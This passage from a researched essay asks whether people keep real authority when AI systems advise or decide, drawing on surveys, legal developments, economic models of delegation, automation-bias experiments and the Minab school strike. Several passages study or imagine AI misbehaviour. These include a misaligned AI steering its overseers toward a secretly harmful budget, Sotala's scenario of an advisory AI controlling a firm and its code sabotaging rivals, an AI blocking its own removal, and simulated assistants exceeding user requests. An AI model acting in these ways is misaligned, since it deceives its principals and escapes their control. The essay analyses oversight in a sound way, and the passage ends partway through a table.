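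Some people also believe AI could make better decisions than their representatives but don't want it to decide for them. In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. When asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf. About half wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. Only 8.4% chose human deciders, so many of those who didn't choose AI were rejecting delegation in general.

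The survey also asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The participants were people who take online surveys, and 67% were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. But a young, online group is unlikely to be unusually hostile to AI.

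Support rose when delegation saved people trouble. A third of respondents would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than attend a longer meeting in person. That situation is closer to how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence, since nobody in it would be asked whether AI should govern.

### What people do in experiments

The experiments began before modern language models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played business-school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had later done. They could use a statistical model built for the same purpose. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Each person then chose whether to be paid for the model's next ten forecasts or their own, at a dollar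 for every forecast that came close.

In forecasting experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat them. They had seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

Later writers often cited the study as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which it doesn't show. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had not seen the model's errors chose it more often than they chose a human. In the first of their own experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some learned that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from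 people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

A score of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they adopted it completely. The average score was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the same advice from people.

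This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Ministers, judges and executives resemble these professionals more than they resemble the general public, so the people who now hold power may be among the slowest to defer to AI.

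But such people may need very little control to feel comfortable. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An organisation could win over its managers by letting them adjust the AI's decisions by a few per cent, which would leave most of each decision to the AI.

Researchers have since tried to explain why some studies find aversion and others find the opposite. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, with over 82,000 reactions to AI, which found that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't require attention to individual circumstances. They tend to favour it for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy, job interviews and diagnosis. This could keep humans in place as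 judges and managers for a long time, because people want whoever sentences or sacks them to understand their case.

Language models may weaken that protection, because people can discuss their circumstances with them, which they cannot do with a statistical formula. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some people already deferred to Claude on highly personal decisions about their relationships. Another large analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

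General aversion to AI is weak and fading. Aversion to AI in authority may last longer, though the evidence is thinner. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people accepted AI that supported officials more readily than AI that replaced them, and consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. Attitudes to AI in court may be easier to change. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports research in which explaining how the AI works made people trust AI-assisted rulings more and appeal less, even when they lost. In such cases, though, a judge still makes the ruling.

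### What the law forbids

Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho passed the first in 2022. It also covers animals, objects and "environmental elements", and its sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The introduced version of the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 249* (2024) barred government bodies from recognising personhood in AI, land or atmospheric gases.

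*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts such bills in twelve states and lists Tennessee as a fourth state that has passed one. However, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed Tennessee's bill as still pending in June 2026. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2. Supporters' motives included religion, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable, so the laws are only partly about power.

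These laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI own what it earns, and they are a small step towards the suspicious society Grace imagines. But they do little to stop people from letting an AI make decisions. The wholesaler's system ran purchasing without owning anything or signing contracts in its own name.

A bill pending in Ohio, House Bill 469, would bar AI from serving as "any officer, director, or manager", BeInCrypto reports, and would make a human criminally liable for what an AI does. This would keep AI off the fourth rung of the ladder, at least in name. The bill defines AI very broadly. *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes the definition as covering any software that can simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving, which might include a warehouse's shift-scheduling program. Delaware, where many large American companies register, already requires directors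 to be human.

The European Union's AI Act restricts AI according to what it does, regardless of its title. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those for hiring, lending, policing and helping judges, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to stop the system and disregard or reverse its output, and must stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, though two people must normally confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. An AI agent could therefore comply, but only if people could supervise it and reverse its decisions.

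None of this binds anyone yet, because an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

European data-protection law is older and in some ways stricter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank can still automate a decision if it needs to for a contract, if a statute allows it or if the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the customer can demand that a person review the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it, so a firm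 can't always escape the rule by having an employee sign what the computer recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor object to laws of this kind.

### Authority that institutions have granted

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, appointed an AI called Diella as a "minister". According to *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (MercoPress, 2025), Diella would manage and award all public contracts and remove humans from the bidding process, which Rama said would make the process completely free of corruption. An AI that could award contracts without anyone's consent would hold a real position of power.

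The law gave Diella no such power. The German broadcaster DW reports that the decree approving the 16-member cabinet didn't list Diella and made Rama responsible for establishing and running the "virtual minister". Diella's recorded speech to parliament that month described it as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune (2025)). *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) describes its procurement role as something Rama announced. Legally, Diella belongs on one of the lowest two rungs. This is almost the reverse of gradual disempowerment, because a human holds the authority behind the AI's title. A prime minister could abuse this arrangement by steering a contract to a friend and attributing the choice to the AI.

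In a trial, Utah has given an AI from the company Doctronic the authority to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to supply 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The reasons for the trial included shortages of doctors and the cost of appointments.

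The checks on Doctronic loosen in stages. A clinician reviews the first 250 renewals, staff then check a 10% sample, and random audits follow as the AI gains autonomy (HLTH (2026)). Doctronic therefore begins as an executor, with a person approving every act, and becomes a supervised agent. How long the first stage lasts is less clear, because JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the figure as 250 renewals for each class of drug. If the 192 drugs fell into 20 classes, clinicians would review 5,000 renewals instead of 250.

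Doctors' groups objected. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk, and that medicine depends on judgement, context and accountability. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called Utah's approach a flawed regulatory playbook.

Courts have moved more cautiously. In March 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court gave some civil judges software that summarises the parties' filings and drafts tentative rulings, according to Kolmogorov Law's *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI* (2026). The judge decides what to issue, but a tentative ruling in a California civil case normally becomes final unless a party asks for a hearing, so a judge who barely read the draft would be giving the software a great deal of influence. In the law firm's survey of 400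 Californians, 64% said they would be uncomfortable with a judge using such software in a lawsuit involving their own business, and almost three quarters had not known that courts were using AI.

Judges are under pressure to accept help from AI. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a conference where speakers described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings. More than 60% of federal judges had used AI in their work, though that figure includes those who had used it only once. Several San Diego judges had tried it and given up because it produced inaccurate information.

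AI companies delegate far more, at least in programming, where AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. These systems are still supervised, since an engineer can discard what they produce. Writing the code doesn't give them the authority to decide which models a company builds or when it releases them.

### Why they withhold it

AI's unreliability explains much of institutions' caution. The San Diego judges stopped using AI because it made mistakes, and Utah removes checks as a system builds up a good record. This kind of withholding will fade as AI improves, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about trials suggests.

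Fear of liability may stop protecting human authority once AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. A California appeals court has warned judges that they can face discipline for signing AI-generated work without checking it, and doctors have similar reasons for care. But suppose doctors make 40 harmful errors in 100,000 prescription renewals and an AI makes 10. A clinic that pays for the damage would save money by using the AI, and its insurer might eventually insist on it. Liability would then protect the human role only where the law requires a person to take the blame, and even there the person may do little except sign.

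Laws that limit AI's authority can stay in force as AI improves, but only while politicians want to keep them. The EU postponed its oversight duties before they took effect. For the Doctronic trial of AI prescription renewals, Utah officials used a 2024 law that lets the state suspend some of its medical licensing rules. The head of the state's AI policy office told Fierce Healthcare (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*) that his department draws and redraws the lines in such rules "all the time". Utah, like some other states, also bans AI personhood, but the ban didn't block the trial because software can renew a prescription without being a legal person.

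The remaining objection is that people should decide matters that affect people, however accurate AI becomes. In the ninth Global Dialogue, at least 45% of every demographic group agreed with a statement of this kind. The objection is close to Amodei's argument about legitimacy, and it is the only one of these reasons that better AI would not weaken. The large majorities against AI lawmakers and AI sentencing suggest that many people sincerely hold it. However, their answers about an imaginary, more accurate AI are weak evidence of how they would behave after it had been right for ten years.

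Most people also have few chances to act on the objection. Pew found that 57% of Americans think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. People can vote against politicians who want to let AI pass sentences or write laws, so human judges and legislators have a fair chance of keeping their offices. But the public doesn't vote on business decisions, such as whether a wholesaler lets an AI choose its suppliers.

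## Whether keeping the office keeps the power

Judges, ministers and generals could keep the final say over AI and still decide very little. Someone who approves whatever an AI recommends has formal authority, but the AI has most of the real authority. Economists studied this problem between bosses and employees long before it arose with AI.

### A boss who doesn't know enough to refuse

The standard model comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). A principal, such as a board of directors, has the right to choose one of several projects, and an agent, such as a manager, helps to investigate them. The two may prefer different projects. At least one project is so bad that neither would choose blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e.

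If the principal knows the options' payoffs, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent knows them, the agent recommends its favourite and she accepts, because she would get nothing by refusing and might do worse by guessing. If neither knows, nothing happens. So the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal knows the payoffs and e is the probability that the agent does.

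Suppose the principal is the hospital's finance director and the agent is an AI adviser that knows the answer 95% of the time.

| Who determines the outcome | Director knows 60% of the time | Director knows 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The director | 60% | 5% |
| The AI | 38% | about 90% |
| Nobody, so nothing happens | 2% | about 5% |

The AI's share rises from 38% to about 90%, even though the director keeps her job and her right to refuse. She might know less because she now supervises forty systems instead of four, or because she has an hour for a decision that used to take a week. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority. Asking the AI to explain itself only partly solves this, because in their model the agent chooses which of its findings to pass on.

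A better AI also gives the director less reason to check. In the model, the value of checking is proportional to 1 − αe, where e is the AI's chance of knowing the answer and α is the fraction of the best possible result that the director gets from the AI's favourite option. Suppose the best budget would save the hospital £10 million and the AI's favourite would save £8 million, so α is 0.8. If the AI knows the answer half the time, each percentage point the director adds to her own chance of knowing is worth £60,000. If the AI knows it 95% of the time, each point is worth £24,000.

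Giving up control in this way can be sensible. When the director's chance of knowing the answer falls from 60% to 5%, the hospital's expected saving falls from £9.0 million to £7.7 million, and the time she saves might be worth more than that £1.3 million difference. But this depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that α is always above zero, which means the agent's favourite project is always better for the principal than doing nothing. That is reasonable for a manager who wants a slightly bigger department, but it may be false for a misaligned AI. If the AI's favourite budget would secretly cost the hospital £10 million, the hospital still gains £2.2 million on average with a director who knows the answer 60% of the time, but loses an average of £8.5 million with one who knows it 5% of the time.

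A director who suspected this wouldn't approve the AI's proposals blindly. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the projects is harmful, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that its proposal isn't the harmful one. This works only if she can verify the agent's evidence. Formal authority is therefore worth much more to someone who distrusts the AI and can check its evidence than to someone who trusts it by mistake.

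### Leaving decisions with people to keep them learning

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a company that must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI has the company's aims but doesn't always know the answer. The employee has somewhat different aims and has to make an effort to learn anything. An employee who expects the AI to decide makes less effort, so the company may prefer to let the employee decide.

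For example, suppose the AI finds the company's best option 80% of the time. The employee's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the company as the best one, while the company's favourite is worth half as much to the employee as their own. With a simple formula for the cost of effort, the employee finds their favourite option 60% of the time when they have the final say, but only 20% of the time when the AI has it. If the best option is worth £100 to the company, it can expect £86 when the employee decides and £83.60 when the AI does, even though the AI is more reliable.

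This reason for keeping humans in charge disappears as AI improves. In the example, the company should put the AI in charge once it finds the best option more than 87.5% of the time. Athey and colleagues also find that a company may prefer a less reliable AI to a more reliable one that costs the same, because the less reliable one keeps its staff alert. Few companies are likely to buy worse software for this reason, particularly if their competitors don't.

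"Learning" in this model means finding out about a single decision, and nothing carries over to the next one. In real work, people keep the skills they build. An employee who works out 60 of every 100 answers gets three times as much practice as one who works out 20, and will probably be much more use when the AI fails. A company that considers only today's decisions, as the one in the model does, will therefore tend to give the AI the final say too early. The problem can also compound, because people with less practice know less, which gives the AI more real authority and leaves them with even less practice. The wholesaler's last buyers retired at the end of a process like this.

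Airlines have faced the same problem for decades. One remedy is to encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. This does little harm when an experienced pilot does it on a clear day. It would do much more harm in a hospital or a ministry if the AI had become far better than the staff.

### How much human reviewers catch

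These models assume that people check sensibly, given what they know and how much effort checking takes. Real reviewers also show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. EU lawmakers had this in mind when they wrote the AI Act's oversight duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort.

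Experts make this mistake too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

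People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who got unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

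A much larger test involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users by default to approve its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

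The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. But in the same report, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People seem to pay much more attention to an occasional large decision than to the fiftieth small one. This is encouraging for a minister who decides ten important questions a month, provided that the thousands of small decisions made elsewhere don't settle those questions first.

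Letting people set their own rules for an AI assistant may not help them control it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these seven. Another group first wrote general rules about spending, deleting, sending and private information. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask each time, and when it asked about one of the seven actions, they said yes 67% of the time. Some of these actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so saying yes wasn't always a mistake. But the people who wrote rules felt about as much in control as the others,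 even though they stopped fewer of the seven actions.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether an AI that browses the web had answered a question correctly. With a redesigned display, 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the AI had followed a reasonable process.

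Some studies of professionals are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies in which experts did realistic work found weaker bias or none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't just copy the chatbot, though some may have ignored it. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise alone isn't enough. Human review probably works best when the reviewer has a stake in the result, enough time, and a way to find the answer without the AI.

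### Advice that nobody dares refuse

People may follow an AI's advice even when they know it is wrong. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala imagines an AI whose official role is only to advise a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Sotala describes such an AI as confined but effectively in control.

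Managers have reason to fear overruling the AI, because if they fail they can't point to its record as an excuse, as they could if they had followed it. Aghion and Tirole's formula leaves this out, because a principal in their model who knows the answer always acts on it. If the director who knew the answer 60% of the time stays silent in half of those cases, they really control only 30% of decisions.

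Sotala also gives a more dramatic example, in which Google follows a strategy AI's advice on product launches and grows too powerful for society to stop. Code written by the AI then secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects. The sabotage is speculative, since it would require that nobody understood the code, but a long run of success would be enough to make a company depend on an AI's advice.

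The manager's excuse may not work, though. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who take the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This could give companies a reason to keep a human in an office that no longer carries much power. The person who signs protects the company and the software's maker, and from outside it looks as if a human is still in charge.

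### Maven and the school in Minab

War is a hard test of human control because decisions are urgent and nobody can reverse a missile strike. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and recommends targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

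On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the errors behind the strike, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

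The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls apparently separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The site was still classified as a military facility when staff later entered it into Maven, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

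The reviewers worked under the conditions that Aghion and Tirole associate with rubber-stamping. The government wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken hours in earlier wars, now took several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which left Central Command's team with one person instead of ten. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, but Palantir says it isn't responsible for finding such problems. If so, those staff were relying on a check that nobody had promised to make. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

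EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The public doesn't know who approved the target, how long they looked at it or what they saw. Nothing published establishes that an AI chose the school by itself, or that Claude contributed to the error. It is also unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake.

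Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans, because people had maintained the outdated data. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report isn't binding.

Human approval of the strike would show who had the formal authority, but not whether the approval was a real check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when neither side knows the answer. At Minab, it seems that nobody who approved the target knew the building was a school, and that the strike still went ahead because they took the database entry to be reliable. Minab is poor evidence that AI takes power for itself, since there is no sign that the software pursued any aim of its own. It is much better evidence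 that a right to refuse protects nobody if the person who holds it never learns of the reason to refuse.

Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags problems human reviewers may have missed. Anthropic similarly responded to careless approvals by letting its automated check replace most of them. Both changes may well prevent harm, but they leave more of the checking to machines.

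### Control without understanding every decision

People often control experts whose work they don't understand. Aghion and Tirole point out that shareholders can't judge most of a company's decisions, and that a president personally controls only a few of a government's. Defenders of human control can reasonably say that ministers don't need to understand each of an AI's choices if they can limit its budget, veto its proposals, dismiss it or ask a competing adviser.

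Budgets are the form of control that requires the least understanding of the AI's decisions. The hospital can limit its AI to £50,000 a payment without knowing why the AI prefers one supplier to another. Budgets fail when the AI can do serious harm with little money, or when officials rely on its advice to set its next budget. They would also be weaker if AI systems could own what they earn, as Salib and Goldstein propose.

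A veto works if people can recognise a bad proposal, even if they couldn't have written a better one. Giving vetoes to several people with different aims may help. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a conflict of interest can give each person more reason to investigate, though an agent can sometimes play its superiors off against each other. But a veto is nearly useless when people can't see the danger in advance, and they will hesitate to use it when refusing is dangerous too. A ship's crew under missile attack, for example, can't refuse every plan they haven't had time to study.

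Being able to dismiss an AI lets people judge its results instead of its proposals. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which an agent acts without prior approval but the principal can step in later at a cost, much as a legislature can impeach a president. The principal steps in only if the loss is greater than the cost of stepping in. If replacing the hospital's AI would cost £5 million, the board has no financial reason to replace it over a mistake that costs £4 million. As people who could do the AI's work leave, replacing it gets more expensive and the board has to tolerate larger mistakes. Dismissal also fails if the bad results stay hidden or appear too late to reverse, or if the AI has gained enough power to prevent its removal.

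Competing advisers could expose errors that a person would miss alone, but the person still has to decide which adviser is right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. The arguments all came from one model, so independent advisers might do better.

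Independence is hard to guarantee, though. Two advisers who each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated. If they rely on the same faulty records, both could be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement would make people more confident. A second targeting system that used the same database as Maven would probably also have classified the school in Minab as a military site.

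## What is lost when humans keep the decision

Even a person who checks carefully may overrule an AI that was right, and everyone else has to wait for the person's decision. If enough work is delayed this way, a whole economy may grow more slowly.

### When the person has the last word

The broadest evidence on single decisions comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever of the two did better alone.

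The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than leaving the AI alone. One set of experiments shows both patterns. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when to trust it.

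For a website that checks 1,000 reviews, giving a person the final say would mean 40 more mistakes than leaving the decision to the AI. Refusing to use AI at all would mean 180 more. So in this example, an AI in a subordinate role still provides most of the benefit.

The rest is harder to get. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Dividing the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each do only what they are better at, might help more, but only three of the experiments tried this and their results were inconclusive.

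These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. But most of the studies scored people on something like accuracy, which usually counts all mistakes equally. On that measure, a reviewer who wrongly overrules the AI forty times and prevents one disaster would look useless.

### Bail

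A well-known bail study compared an algorithm with judges, who hold the power to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges base that decision partly on what they think the defendant will do if released. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and colleagues built an algorithm to make that prediction. In their simulation, it could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Project Could Help Judges to Cut Crime* (2017). The final version of the study came out in 2018.

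This comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by comparing stricter judges with more lenient ones. The stricter judges jailed more people, but the extra people came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If those judges had picked the riskiest defendants instead, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing about half as many extra people. Judges also released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and the police rearrested 62.7% of those released.

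Judges might have had good reasons that the algorithm ignored. An innocent person can lose a job, a home or access to medicine after even a short stay in jail, as Courthouse News points out, and crime figures leave that out. The economist Ashesh Rambachan partly answered this objection in a later study of 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. Rambachan found that at least 32% of the judges decided in ways that didn't fit any consistent weighing of the risks, so they were making mistakes whatever they were trying to achieve. But Kleinberg's study was a simulation in which no court released anyone on the algorithm's advice, so how well the algorithm would have done in a real courtroom is less certain.

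### Patients and passengers

Some evidence from medicine suggests that human review is worthwhile. In the Pakistani trial described in the previous section, doctors scored about 12 percentage points lower when half of the AI's recommendations contained planted errors. If the whole drop came from the cases with errors, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. This is a serious loss, but doctors who followed every planted error would probably have lost far more.

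However, any reviewer looks valuable when the AI is wrong half the time. If it were wrong in one case in fifty, doctors would have few errors to catch and many chances to reject good advice. A score on written cases also doesn't measure how long patients wait or whether they recover. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals could produce better evidence. The state could compare the harm to patients while clinicians checked every renewal with the harm after they began checking only a sample.

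By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about 271 million miles on real roads in five American areas. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. According to Waymo, an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer that injured someone at a junction.

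These are large differences, and refusing to let software drive would mean giving them up. But the human average includes drunk and sleepy drivers, and a careful driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. The company also chose where its taxis operate. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths alone reliably. Crash figures also don't include blocked streets or drivers who lose their jobs.

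Driving is also a task, not a position of power. Nobody has compared an AI with a minister or a chief executive over several years of real decisions, so the best evidence of what people lose by keeping control comes from jobs that carry little power.

### One slow step

Human approval also takes time. Suppose a city takes 100 days to process an application for a block of flats, with 90 days for surveys, drawings and legal checks and 10 for an official's approval. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days and the whole process takes 10.9. The whole process is only about 9.2 times faster because the official's approval still takes 10 days.

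The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / [h + (1 − h)/k],

where h is the share of the original time that people keep and k is how many times faster AI does the rest. As k grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/h. With h at 10%, the limit is 10. If people kept only 1% of the original time and k were 100, the process would run about 50 times faster, and the limit would be 100. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967.

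The formula also shows why the pressure to shorten human review grows as AI gets faster. If the city replaced its AI with one ten times as fast, the process would still take 10.1 days, whereas halving the official's time would cut it to 5.9 days. Once the AI is fast, shortening the review is almost the only way to save time, even if the review is already too hurried to catch much.

But a review that takes ten days may need only two hours of anyone's attention, because the file spends the rest of the time in a queue. The city could shorten the queue without weakening the check by paying for more officials, so the limit of 10 comes partly from staffing. How much the remaining delay matters depends on the decision, since approval for a block of flats can wait a week but the response to an incoming missile can't.

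### Weak links in an economy

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies similar reasoning to economic growth, comparing production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices (a standard step in many calculations) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth therefore speeds up a great deal only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

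Jones mainly has in mind tasks that AI can't yet do. A task that the law reserves for people would slow growth in the same way, because output depends on who does the task and how fast, regardless of why AI isn't doing it.

How much it would slow growth depends on how easily the economy can use more of one thing in place of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution and write it as σ. Car bodies and wheels have a σ close to zero, because extra bodies are useless without wheels. Tea and coffee have a high σ, because most people will drink more of one if the other runs short. In a simple economy with only two kinds of task,

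output = [h + (1 − h) × k^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where h is now the share of total costs that goes on tasks reserved for people, and k is how many times more AI produces of everything else. At exactly σ = 1 the formula becomes k^(1−h). If h is 10%, the results are as follows.

| σ | Output when AI does 100 times more of the rest | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 times today's | 2.2 times today's |
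| 0.5 | 9.2 times today's | 10 times today's |
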